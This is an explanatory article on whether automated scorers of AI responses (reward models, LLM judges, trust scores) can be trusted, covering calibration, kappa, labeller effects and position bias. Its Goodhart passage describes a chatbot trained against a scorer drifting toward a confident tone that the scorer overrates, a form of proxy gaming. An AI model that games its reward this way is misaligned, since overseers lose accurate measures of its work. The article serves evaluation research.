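# Can automated scorers of AI responses be trusted? Validity, calibration and Goodhart effects

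## What automated scorers are and how a score can mislead

An automated scorer is a program or model that assigns a score or verdict to an AI system's response without a human reading it. Companies run scorers on their chatbots' output, researchers use them to rank models, and developers feed the scores back into training. The scores stand in for human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. A scorer that works well for one job can be close to useless for another.

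OpenAI's developer guide *Building an LLM-as-a-judge evaluation to detect hallucinations with Braintrust* gives the example of a customer asking a shop's support chatbot about the return policy. The correct answer is that customers can return items within 30 days of purchase, and the bot writes that they can return items within 30 days. Suppose the shop wants to score every such reply from 0 to 1.

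### Kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a rule. A program can count the characters that differ between the reply and the stored answer, but it would mark the bot's reply wrong because two words are missing. A looser rule could look for the string "30 days", but it would also pass a reply that says refunds take 30 days. Rules work well when the requirement is itself a rule. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses small programs to check whether replies follow instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Programmers check generated code with unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected output.

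A reward model is a model that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, and developers use it mainly to train other models. To build one, they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a mark on the better response in each pair (usually from a human), and fit the model so that its scores predict the marks. In the standard formula, which Malik and colleagues also use, two responses with scores r₁ and r₂ give

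P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Only the difference between the scores matters here. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means the higher-scoring reply has about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing. So a raw reward has no fixed zero, and rescaling it to between 0 and 1 does not give the chance that the reply is correct.

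An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic formats. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one response. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. The prompt can include a reference answer in both formats. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single-answer grading takes less computation when there are many systems, but it misses more of these differences, and its scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

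A judge can also score a reply with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. For the shop, one criterion might be that the reply gives the 30-day limit and another that it invents no conditions. Developers now grade health chatbots against criteria that experts wrote, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental hygiene coach.

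Some products show a trust score beside each answer, meant to show how far the user can rely on it. The shop's staff, for example, might see 0.92 next to the reply about returns. Any of the methods above can produce such a score, and so can signals from the model that wrote the reply.

The score depends heavily on the format. In one version of its judge, OpenAI asks for a rating from 1 to 10, then subtracts 1 and divides by 9. In another, the judge picks one of five descriptions and the code converts the choice to a score: 1 for a reply with all the same details as the expert answer, 0.5 for a consistent but incomplete one, and 0 for one that contradicts it. The bot's reply, without "of purchase", could easily get 9 out of 10 from the first judge, which converts to 0.89, and 0.5 from the second. Neither score is a frequency, and the 0.5 is a constant that a programmer put in the code.

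### Why automated scoring spread

Evaluators had few ways to score open-ended replies. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and thought it extremely hard to write rules for questions without a single right answer. Their study used about 3,000 votes from 58 raters and another 3,000 or so from the public on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gathered far more, some 541,000 judgments from 21 models in five weeks. They list one of those models, GPT-4o, at $2.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a judging prompt of a thousand tokens costs a quarter of a cent.

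Low cost alone would not have justified using models as judges. Some evidence that they judged well came from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who wrote 80 two-turn questions, the MT-Bench set, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered the questions. Then 58 raters, mostly graduate students, said which of two answers they preferred, and so did GPT-4. The study defined agreement as the chance that two randomly picked raters choose alike on a randomly picked question. On the first turn, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85 per cent of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

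If a second human is an acceptable stand-in for the first, and GPT-4 matches the first human as often as the second human does, then GPT-4 is an acceptable stand-in too. This is a good argument, but it covers only preferences between chat answers. The 85 per cent figure excludes every comparison that either side judged a tie. Agreement also ranged from about 70 per cent when two models were close in quality to nearly 100 per cent when one was far better, so the overall figure depends on how many pairs were unevenly matched.

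The verdicts also merged accuracy, relevance and creativity into one preference, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledged. GPT-4 did much worse when judging correctness alone. It graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and passed a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out separately. This sort of error matters to the shop because a customer may well prefer a friendly reply that gives the wrong number of days.

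Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that others adopted the method faster than they checked it. The early validation work mostly correlated judges' scores with human ratings from existing benchmarks. Those ratings were often based on vague instructions and undefined criteria, so a high correlation with them is hard to interpret.

### Three uses of the same score

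The shop could use its score to estimate an average, such as the share of last month's replies that were correct. It could use the score as a gate, sending a reply to the customer only if the score clears a cut-off. Or it could use the score as a target, either by generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score or by training the bot to score higher.

Suppose the bot writes 1,000 replies and 900 are correct. The judge wrongly rejects 50 of the correct replies and wrongly accepts 50 of the 100 incorrect ones. It therefore accepts 900 replies in total, and the shop's estimate of 90 per cent correct is exactly right. But the judge is a poor gate, because half of the incorrect replies reach customers. The estimate was also right partly by luck, because the two kinds of error happened to cancel out. If the bot gets worse and only 700 of its next 1,000 replies are correct,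 a judge with the same error rates accepts about 811 of them, and the estimate is 11 points too high.

Selecting a reply is a different task, because the judge has to rank several replies to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. The scores correlated moderately with the reference labels (r = 0.47), but choosing the top-scored response achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. The scores and the labels both varied mostly between prompts, because some prompts drew good responses from every candidate and others drew poor ones. In the shop example, a judge could correlate with human labels just by scoring replies about returns high and replies about billing low, but this would not help it choose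 among four replies to the same billing question. Landesberg adds that an overall correlation can still be the right check for someone who only wants to compare whole models across many prompts.

A high benchmark score is even less of a guarantee that a reward model will work well for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that the top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the models they were used to train. Malik and colleagues got better results with its successor, RewardBench 2, whose scores correlate well with performance in best-of-n selection. But they found that training performance can drop a lot if the reward model and the model being trained come from different base models.

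### What it means for a score to be good

Reliability is the degree to which a scorer gives the same result when it scores the same thing again. It concerns random error, and checking it takes no human labels, which is probably one reason researchers check it so often. The character-counting rule is perfectly reliable and still rejects a good answer about returns. Norman and colleagues found the same problem in a language model. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat agreement in their study, 0.992, but its verdicts depended partly on the order of the two answers: the first-placed answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from the even split expected from an unbiased judge. Some papers use the word more broadly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), "reliability" includes accuracy and resistance to bias, so readers need to check which meaning is intended when a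 judge is called reliable.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. If the shop labels its score "accuracy" and the score goes up when the reply gets longer or more polite, the label is wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by taking 23 answers that contained a list and padding each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so 9 per cent of the time, though all of them had correctly called a tie between identical answers. (Norman and colleagues saw almost no such length effect in their 2026 judges, at least with one pairwise prompt.)

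A score can respond to the right property and still be too coarse to separate one response from another. Discrimination is how well scores rank good responses above bad ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good response scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Coarse scores lower AUROC by creating ties. Landesberg's judge could score responses anywhere from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, and two thirds of its comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties.

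Calibration is the match between stated scores and observed frequencies. Of the replies that get 0.9, nine in ten should be right. Calibration and discrimination come apart completely in two easy cases:

- A scorer that gives every reply 0.9, for a bot that is right 90 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated. It gets the average right and is worthless as a gate, with an AUROC of 0.5.
- A scorer that gives every correct reply 0.6 and every wrong reply 0.5 has an AUROC of 1. Its numbers are badly off as probabilities, since none of the replies at 0.5 is right, and a shop that sets its cut-off at 0.8 would block every reply the bot writes.

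Once there is a cut-off, the shop needs two rates, which can differ a lot. The true positive rate is the share of good responses that the scorer accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of bad responses that it rejects. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. The model was wrong on 4.7 per cent of its verdicts, and in nearly all of those it accepted a point that was missing from the answer. It accepted 10.4 per cent of the missing points and rejected 0.1 per cent of those that were present.

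Testing a judge only on wrong answers doesn't show whether it would accept correct ones. OpenAI's guide reports that the best version of its judge scored 98 per cent on 270 invented answers, but all of them were known to be wrong, so a program that returned 0 for every answer would have scored 100 per cent.

Overall agreement can mislead in a similar way. In the example of 1,000 replies with 900 correct, the judge agrees with the truth 90 per cent of the time, but so does a program that accepts everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The judge's kappa is 0.44, while the program's is 0. Norman and colleagues estimate that the "85 per cent agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

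A high correlation with human scores can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. A judge that scores every reply one grade lower than the human raters do correlates with them perfectly but never agrees with them. Of the 54 judges tested in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a test of agreement based on kappa.

Suppose a scorer passes all of these tests on last month's replies, and the shop then trains the bot to score higher. Under the Goodhart effect, a proxy (a measurable stand-in for a goal) becomes less closely tied to the goal once people select or optimise for the proxy. For example, if the scorer gives slightly too much credit for a confident tone, that hardly matters while few replies sound confident. But training rewards confidence along with correctness, so the bot's new replies may be full of the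 confident tone that the scorer overrates, and the validation study included no replies like them.

The 2023 paper itself contains weak evidence of a Goodhart effect. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 good conversations, and its MT-Bench score from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on a far larger set of conversations raised the MMLU score to 47.1 but left the GPT-4 score at 6.00. A model's score from a judge can therefore double while its score on a test of knowledge barely changes. The evidence for a Goodhart effect is weak because nobody had optimised the model against GPT-4's scores, and users may really like the new style better.

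## How a trust score is computed

A shop's staff might see a trust score of 0.92 beside their chatbot's reply about returns. Software can compute this score from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its reply, the agreement among several replies to the same question, the model's rating of its own reply, or a judge's check of the reply against the shop's documents. Some products combine several of these measures into a weighted total.

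### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. Scoring software records the probability of each token the model actually wrote. Suppose the bot wrote the three tokens "within 30 days" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Their product, 0.68, is the probability of the whole phrase. But the product shrinks with each added token, so long replies would get low scores just for their length. One fix is to take the geometric mean, which is 0.88 here. Another is to take the lowest probability, 0.8, because a single wrong token, such as the number of days, can make the whole reply false.

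These scores take little extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But they measure how predictable the wording was. The bot could write "within 30 days", "up to 30 days after purchase" or "for a month", and each wording gets only part of the total probability, so the score can be too low even if the model would never give any other time limit. The score can also be too high when the answer repeats a common misconception, because that is easy to predict.

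Many companies, including Anthropic, also do not give developers their models' token probabilities, according to *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026). Goh and Mueller therefore had to leave token-probability scores out of their tests on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They work for Cleanlab, a company that offers trust scoring as a service.

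### Agreement among repeated samples

Anyone who can send questions to a model can compute a trust score by sending the same question several times. With some randomness switched on, the model writes a new reply each time, and software measures how well the replies agree. The idea is that a model that has learned the returns policy will keep giving the same time limit, while a model that is guessing will give different ones.

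The software needs a way to compare two replies. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, list the usual options. Exact match gives 1 if the texts are identical and 0 if they are not, so it treats "30 days" and "thirty days" as a disagreement. Other options use a natural language inference model, which reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The software can then use the entailment probability, or 1 minus the contradiction probability. The choice matters. A sample that says only "Yes, you can return it" neither entails nor contradicts the 30-day limit, so it counts against the bot's reply under the first option and in its favour under the second. The final score is the average over the m samples:

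score = (1/m) × Σ η(yⱼ, y₀),

where y₀ is the reply the customer sees, yⱼ is one of the other samples and η is the chosen comparison.

Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, starts from the same samples. The software sorts them into groups with the same meaning, putting two samples together if each entails the other. It then adds up the probabilities of the samples in each group and calculates

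SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the probability that belongs to meaning c. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can take their place, as in the version that Bouchard and colleagues test.

Suppose the bot answers ten times, and eight replies mean 30 days while two mean 60. The entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 0.50 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten replies with the same meaning give 0, whether that meaning is 30 days or 60, so a false answer looks completely certain if the bot repeats it every time.

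Entropy rises as replies disagree more, so developers have to invert it to get a trust score. One way is to divide it by its maximum and subtract the result from 1. The eight-to-two split then scores 0.78. A bot that says 30 days half the time and 60 days the other half scores 0.70, which is fairly high for an even split. Each question gets one entropy value, so the eight correct replies and the two incorrect ones all score 0.78. The shop therefore can't use semantic entropy alone to choose which of the ten to send.

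*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) claims only that its method detects some hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model). The method targets confabulations, which the paper defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

Long replies need an extra step, because a reply can be right about the 30 days and wrong about who pays the postage. Bouchard and colleagues have a language model split the reply into separate claims. They score each claim by how strongly the other samples entail it, then average the scores. In their tests, this simple comparison matched or beat more complicated ones, and scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences. Software can also use the scores to delete the weakest claims before the customer sees the reply, which they found very effective at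 making long replies more factual.

### The model's rating of its own reply

Software can also prompt the model to rate its own answer. One method, usually called P(True), gives the model the question and its answer, and prompts it to judge whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Another method prompts the model for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Both methods can catch a slip that the model can detect when given its answer again. They are much less likely to catch a false statement that the model learned in training, because the same training shapes both the answer and the rating.

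Chen and Mueller's BSDetector, the method of *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023), combines this self-rating with agreement among samples. Its score is a weighted sum,

C = βO + (1 − β)S,

where O is the consistency of the reply with the other samples, S is the self-rating, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.7 and the bot says 60 days in every sample, so that O is 1. If the model then gives its answer a self-rating of 0.6, the total is 0.88. Even a self-rating of 0 would bring it down only to 0.70. The weight therefore limits how far one signal can overrule the other.

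Chen and Mueller tested the score by generating five answers to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy rose from 47.5 to 69.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only from 72.7 to 73.2 per cent on CSQA, a set of common-sense questions. The method needed ten times as much computation as a single answer. Chen and Mueller were testing their own method, and they compared it with a single answer generated without randomness. A majority vote among the five answers might have produced some of the same gain.

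### A judge's check against documents

None of these signals uses evidence from outside the model. But the shop has a written returns policy, so a judge can compare the reply with it.

Goh and Mueller built a scorer of this type, CONSTRUCT, for the narrower task of scoring structured outputs, where a model reads a document and fills in named fields, such as the vendor, date and total of an invoice. A second model, the verifier, receives the original instructions, the document and the completed fields, along with five prompts that the software can send at the same time. One prompt has the verifier argue that the output is wrong and then give a confidence score from 0 to 100. Others have it score each field. A third type has it list the suspicious fields before it scores the whole output. The software then gives each listed field 0.1 and every other field 0.9, constants that Goh and Mueller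 picked. They considered using the verifier's token probabilities instead but found them overconfident and noisy.

In the CONSTRUCT paper's worked example, an invoice is dated 12 February 2024 and totals $1,530.00, but the model gives the date as 31 February and the total as $1,530.50. CONSTRUCT scores the vendor at 0.99, the currency at 0.98, the total at 0.16 and the date at 0.03. A plain average of these scores would be 0.54, which makes the output look half right. CONSTRUCT relies partly on the harmonic mean, which is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score. Here it is 0.10, because low scores add the most to that sum. Averaging this with the verifier's scores for the whole document gives the published overall score of 0.18.

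The harmonic mean suits this task because a single wrong field can make a whole record unusable. On one of the four datasets, which has fields for 56 kinds of personal information, GPT-5 filled in 97.9 per cent of the fields correctly but got every field right in only 46 per cent of the documents.

Goh and Mueller report that CONSTRUCT was better than a single LLM judge or average token probability at ranking wrong outputs below right ones, on all four datasets and for all five models. Dropping any one of the five prompts lowered the AUROC by 3 to 6 per cent. The result should be treated with some caution because a vendor tested its own method on datasets that it had written or cleaned up. There was a good reason for the cleaning, though, because in one public dataset the answer marked correct gave the date of an examination as somebody's date of birth, so a scorer that caught this mistake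 would have been scored as wrong.

A check against documents can't catch an error that is also in the documents. If the shop has cut its limit to 14 days but nobody has updated the policy page, a reply that says 30 days will pass.

### Errors that each signal misses

Agreement among samples detects errors when the model's answers to a question vary, because disagreement lowers the score. But if the model gives the same false answer 99 times out of 100, ten samples will all agree about 90 per cent of the time. Taking a hundred samples would not help much, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats that answer.

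*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) classifies wrong answers by whether they vary from sample to sample and whether the model assigns their tokens a high probability.

| Type of error | Across samples | Token probability | Signals that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Varies | Low | Agreement, token probabilities, judge |
| Drift | Varies | High | Agreement, judge |
| Knotted | Stays the same | Low | Token probabilities, judge |
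| Entrenched | Stays the same | High | Only a judge with different training |

Entrenched errors include more than common myths. Chauhan asked models for facts about obscure people, such as their occupation, and found that a model would sometimes repeatedly and confidently give the most common answer for that kind of question, such as "politician". In these cases the model has no information about the person but still scores as certain on both measures.

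Chauhan compared 15 scorers on short answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to four sets of about 500 questions. Six scorers measured agreement among samples, five used token probabilities (including P(True)), and four were LLM judges. On TriviaQA, the best scorer of each kind reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama's answers, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o's and 0.63 to 0.67 for Gemini's. These figures are slightly too high, because Chauhan picked the best scorers using the same questions.

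Chauhan's explanation is that stronger models make fewer wavering errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors are entrenched. This is plausible, because Llama got 59 per cent of the trivia questions right while the other two got over 80 per cent, and the errors that disappeared may well have been the easily detected ones. But the pattern reverses on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, where the best agreement score reached 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.79 for Gemini, compared with 0.67 for Llama. So trust scores don't always get worse as models improve, and a company that switches to a new model has to test its scorer again.

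The worst results came from SelfAware, a set of questions that nobody can answer. The best scorer of each kind got between 0.48 and 0.59, which is close to chance. For GPT-4o, P(True) fell to 0.33, so it tended to rate made-up answers above refusals. Agreement fails here because a model that always refuses is as consistent as one that always invents the same answer, and judges fail because they can't answer the questions either.

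Some of the collapse may come from how Chauhan marked the answers. A response counted as correct only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer", so a reply that rejected the question in other words counted as a fabrication. Only 36 to 60 of each model's 500 responses counted as correct, which makes the estimates imprecise.

Combining signals helps when they miss different errors. For Llama's trivia answers, a weighted average of three scorers reached 0.94 on held-out questions, compared with 0.89 for the best judge alone. For GPT-4o on PopQA, the figures were 0.86 and 0.79. But no choice of weights got above 0.61 on SelfAware, since a weighted average of uninformative scores is also uninformative. Chauhan recommends sending unanswerable questions to a refusal or a document search before any scoring. For example, if a customer asks what the returns policy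 will be in five years, the shop shouldn't rely on a low trust score to stop the reply.

### How the labels affect the measured quality

Computing an AUROC requires a person or a program to decide which answers were correct. Researchers often use another automated method for this, and its mistakes can make a detector look much better or worse than it is.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE-L, a common choice of labeller. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a stored answer, in the same order but not necessarily next to each other. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into a score between 0 and 1. Studies of hallucination detectors often count anything under 0.3 as a hallucination. If the stored answer is "30 days" and the bot writes "You can return any item to us within 30 days of buying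 it", the reply contains the whole stored answer, but only 2 of its 13 words match. It scores 0.27, so it is counted as a hallucination even though it is correct.

The study checked two labellers, ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini, against three human annotators on 200 answers. Agreement with the humans was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample, because the study deliberately included answers on which the two labellers disagreed.

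Switching the labeller changed the apparent quality of the detectors and their ranking. Eigenscore measures how much a model's internal representations vary across repeated answers. On the same Llama 3.1 8B answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, its AUROC was 0.816 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.686 with GPT-4o-mini's. Eigenscore beat semantic entropy (0.778) with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy was the best of the six detectors tested, at 0.742, when GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels.

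Answer length seems to explain this. ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong almost automatically (in this study, any answer over 100 tokens fell below 0.3), and Eigenscore's values for Llama had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length. A detector that mostly tracks length will look excellent when the labels also track length. Length was still a useful signal, since wrong answers tended to be longer. When the study scored answers by the average length of ten samples, it got an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama with GPT-4o-mini's labels, close to the 0.77 for semantic entropy, a more complicated method. But a shop that used length as its trust score would block its most thorough replies.

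Labelling answers with ROUGE-L does not always inflate detectors' scores. Semantic entropy's score for Llama on TriviaQA rose from 0.769 to 0.832 when GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers instead. A bad enough labeller can make every detector look useless. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two small models, using word overlap to label answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All four had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. The labeller marked about 60 per cent of the models' answers as correct, while published results for models of that size are below 30 per cent. On TriviaQA, with a different labeller, the same detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.89. A simple measure of shared words did about as well there as semantic entropy, but the comparison is very imprecise because the models got only 12 and 5 of their 200 questions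 right.

Chauhan's figures also depend on a labeller. On TriviaQA and PopQA, an answer counted as correct if it contained the stored answer anywhere in the text. Unlike ROUGE-L, this rule doesn't lower the scores of long answers, but like the shop's search for the string "30 days", it can mark wrong answers as correct. The drop from Llama to GPT-4o might look different with human labels.

### Composite scores

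The scores so far all estimate whether the reply is correct. Some vendors use "trust score" more broadly. *What Is a Trust Score?*, by the evaluation software company FutureAGI, describes a weighted total of separate scores for properties such as faithfulness to the documents, safety and fairness. One of its examples weights these three at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Suppose the shop adopts those weights and scores three replies. Reply A invents a policy condition. Reply B gets the policy right but tells the customer to post back a damaged battery in an ordinary envelope. Reply C also gets the policy right but is insulting about the customer's age.

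| Reply | Faithfulness (weight 0.5) | Safety (weight 0.3) | Fairness (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

All three replies score 0.85, so they all pass a cut-off of 0.8. The shop would want to handle each one differently, but the total doesn't show which problem a reply has. Most replies about returns are also completely safe and fair, so they start with 0.5 before anyone has checked their facts.

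FutureAGI itself warns that a total of 0.85 can hide a component score of 0.3. It recommends keeping the component scores visible and never using the total as the only gate. Its longer example scores a financial chatbot on five components, with harmful advice weighted at 0.15. If the other four components each score 0.95, a reply with the worst score for harmful advice, 0, still gets a total of 0.81.

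It is hard to say what property the 0.85 measures. The shop can check a score that claims to track correctness by looking up the policy and seeing whether the reply was right, but it has no comparable check for the total. The total also depends on how the components are weighted. With weights of 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.3 for safety, losing 0.3 of faithfulness counts exactly the same as losing 0.5 of safety. Whether that trade-off is right depends on what matters to the shop, and no measurement of the replies could settle it. If the shop thinks that any serious failure should block a reply, it should set a separate cut-off for each component or use the lowest component as the score. The harmonic mean in CONSTRUCT is a less strict version of the same idea.

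Another option is to fit the weights to human ratings, so that the total predicts how those raters would score a response. Cleanlab, the company behind CONSTRUCT, does this for answers to trivia questions in its tutorial *Add custom evaluation criteria for LLM outputs*. The raters wanted answers to be short as well as correct. Cleanlab's general trust score had a rank correlation of 0.54 with their ratings. Fitting a combination of that score and a conciseness score to the ratings raised the correlation to 0.72. But the tutorial measured the correlation on the same answers it used for fitting, so the correlation on new answers would probably be lower.

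The fitted score also no longer measures trust in the ordinary sense. For example, when asked where Bonar Law, a British prime minister, was born, the model correctly answered Canada but added padding about his political legacy. The raters gave this answer 0 because it was too long. Its general trust score was 0.65 and its fitted score was 0.14, but the low fitted score doesn't indicate doubt that he was born in Canada.

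## Agreement with human raters and stability on repetition

Teams usually test whether an automated judge can replace a human rater by having both rate the same responses and counting how often they agree. Researchers often also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

### Cohen's kappa

The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of replies on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same approval rate but gave verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

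In the earlier example of 1,000 replies with 900 good ones, the judge and the program that accepts everything each agree with a careful human 90 per cent of the time. The human approves 90 per cent of replies, so the program's chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and its kappa is 0. The judge also approves 90 per cent, so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its kappa is (0.9 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

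Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad replies. If the bot improves until 990 of its 1,000 replies are good, and the judge keeps the same error rates, agreement rises to 94 per cent while kappa falls to 0.13. Comparing kappas from two sets of replies is therefore risky unless the sets contain similar shares of bad ones, and it's worth reporting the true positive and true negative rates too.

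### How 21 judges compare with human labels

The largest comparison of judges so far is the audit by Norman and colleagues, which covers 21 models released up to March 2026. They used three sets of paired answers: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where people chose the chat answer they preferred; 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and 2,981 from RewardBench, where each pair has a chosen and a rejected answer. The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human label 84.9 per cent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. For all 21 judges, kappa on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement.

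Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this can't be the whole explanation. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because the labels are a fairly even mix of "A", "B" and "tie". At that rate, 84.9 per cent agreement gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.77. Even if chance agreement were one half, as it would be with two equally common labels, kappa would be 0.70.

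Most of the remaining difference probably comes from ties. The 84.9 per cent covers only the comparisons in which the human picked a winner, while the kappa seems to cover all of them, since the audit describes the labels behind it as three-way. A kappa of 0.511 with one-third chance agreement corresponds to 67 per cent agreement. This is close to the 66 per cent that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on the same benchmark in 2023 when they included ties. Without ties, they found 85 per cent. On this reading, including ties accounts for about 17 of the 34 points and correcting for chance accounts for about 16. The split is rough, since ties would account for about 14 points if chance agreement were 40 per cent.

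RewardBench provides a check because its human labels include no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with them 95.6 per cent of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.91 if the two labels were equally common. The published kappa is 0.898, so the correction for chance explains most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa.

The ties matter because LLM judges are bad at recognising them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25 per cent of single-turn comparisons. Suppose the shop compares two equally good versions of its bot. A judge like this will still name a winner for nearly every pair of answers, and if it slightly favours longer answers, the wordier version will seem to be an improvement.

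Still, 0.511 is not a bad result for MT-Bench, because two human raters in the 2023 study agreed 63 per cent of the time with ties included. By the same calculation, that is a kappa of about 0.45.

### Why rankings change between benchmarks

The judges' kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, from 0.616 to 0.898 on RewardBench, and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Some judges with similar kappas on one benchmark had very different kappas on another, as these figures from Norman and colleagues show (ranks out of 21 in brackets).

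| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Llama's rank changes the most, by 15 places, since the published kappas put it 5th in one ranking and 20th in another. The audit's text also gives 15 as the maximum, but its abstract incorrectly gives 14.

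Part of the explanation is that the MT-Bench scores are bunched together. Neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, so a tiny change in kappa can move a judge several places. But bunching can't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are level on MT-Bench and 0.3 apart on JudgeBench. JudgeBench requires a judge to work out which answer is correct in subjects such as maths and coding, and a model can be good at predicting which answer people like without being able to do that. Neither benchmark covers returns, but JudgeBench is probably more relevant to a shop whose main worry is a wrong returns policy.

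These figures may also understate some judges' ability. To keep the comparison even, Norman and colleagues turned off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in most models that have it, and reasoning is likely to help most on JudgeBench problems.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if its choice between two answers depends on which one it reads first. To measure this, testers show the judge each pair in both orders and calculate the flip rate, which is the share of pairs for which its choice changes.

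A judge can have severe position bias even if its verdicts rarely change between runs. Suppose it sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders. For 81 pairs it picks the same answer both times, and for the other 19 it picks whichever answer comes first. If a repeat of the test produced the same 200 verdicts, the judge's test-retest reliability (the agreement between repeated runs on the same material) would be perfect, even though the order of the answers decided 19 per cent of the pairs.

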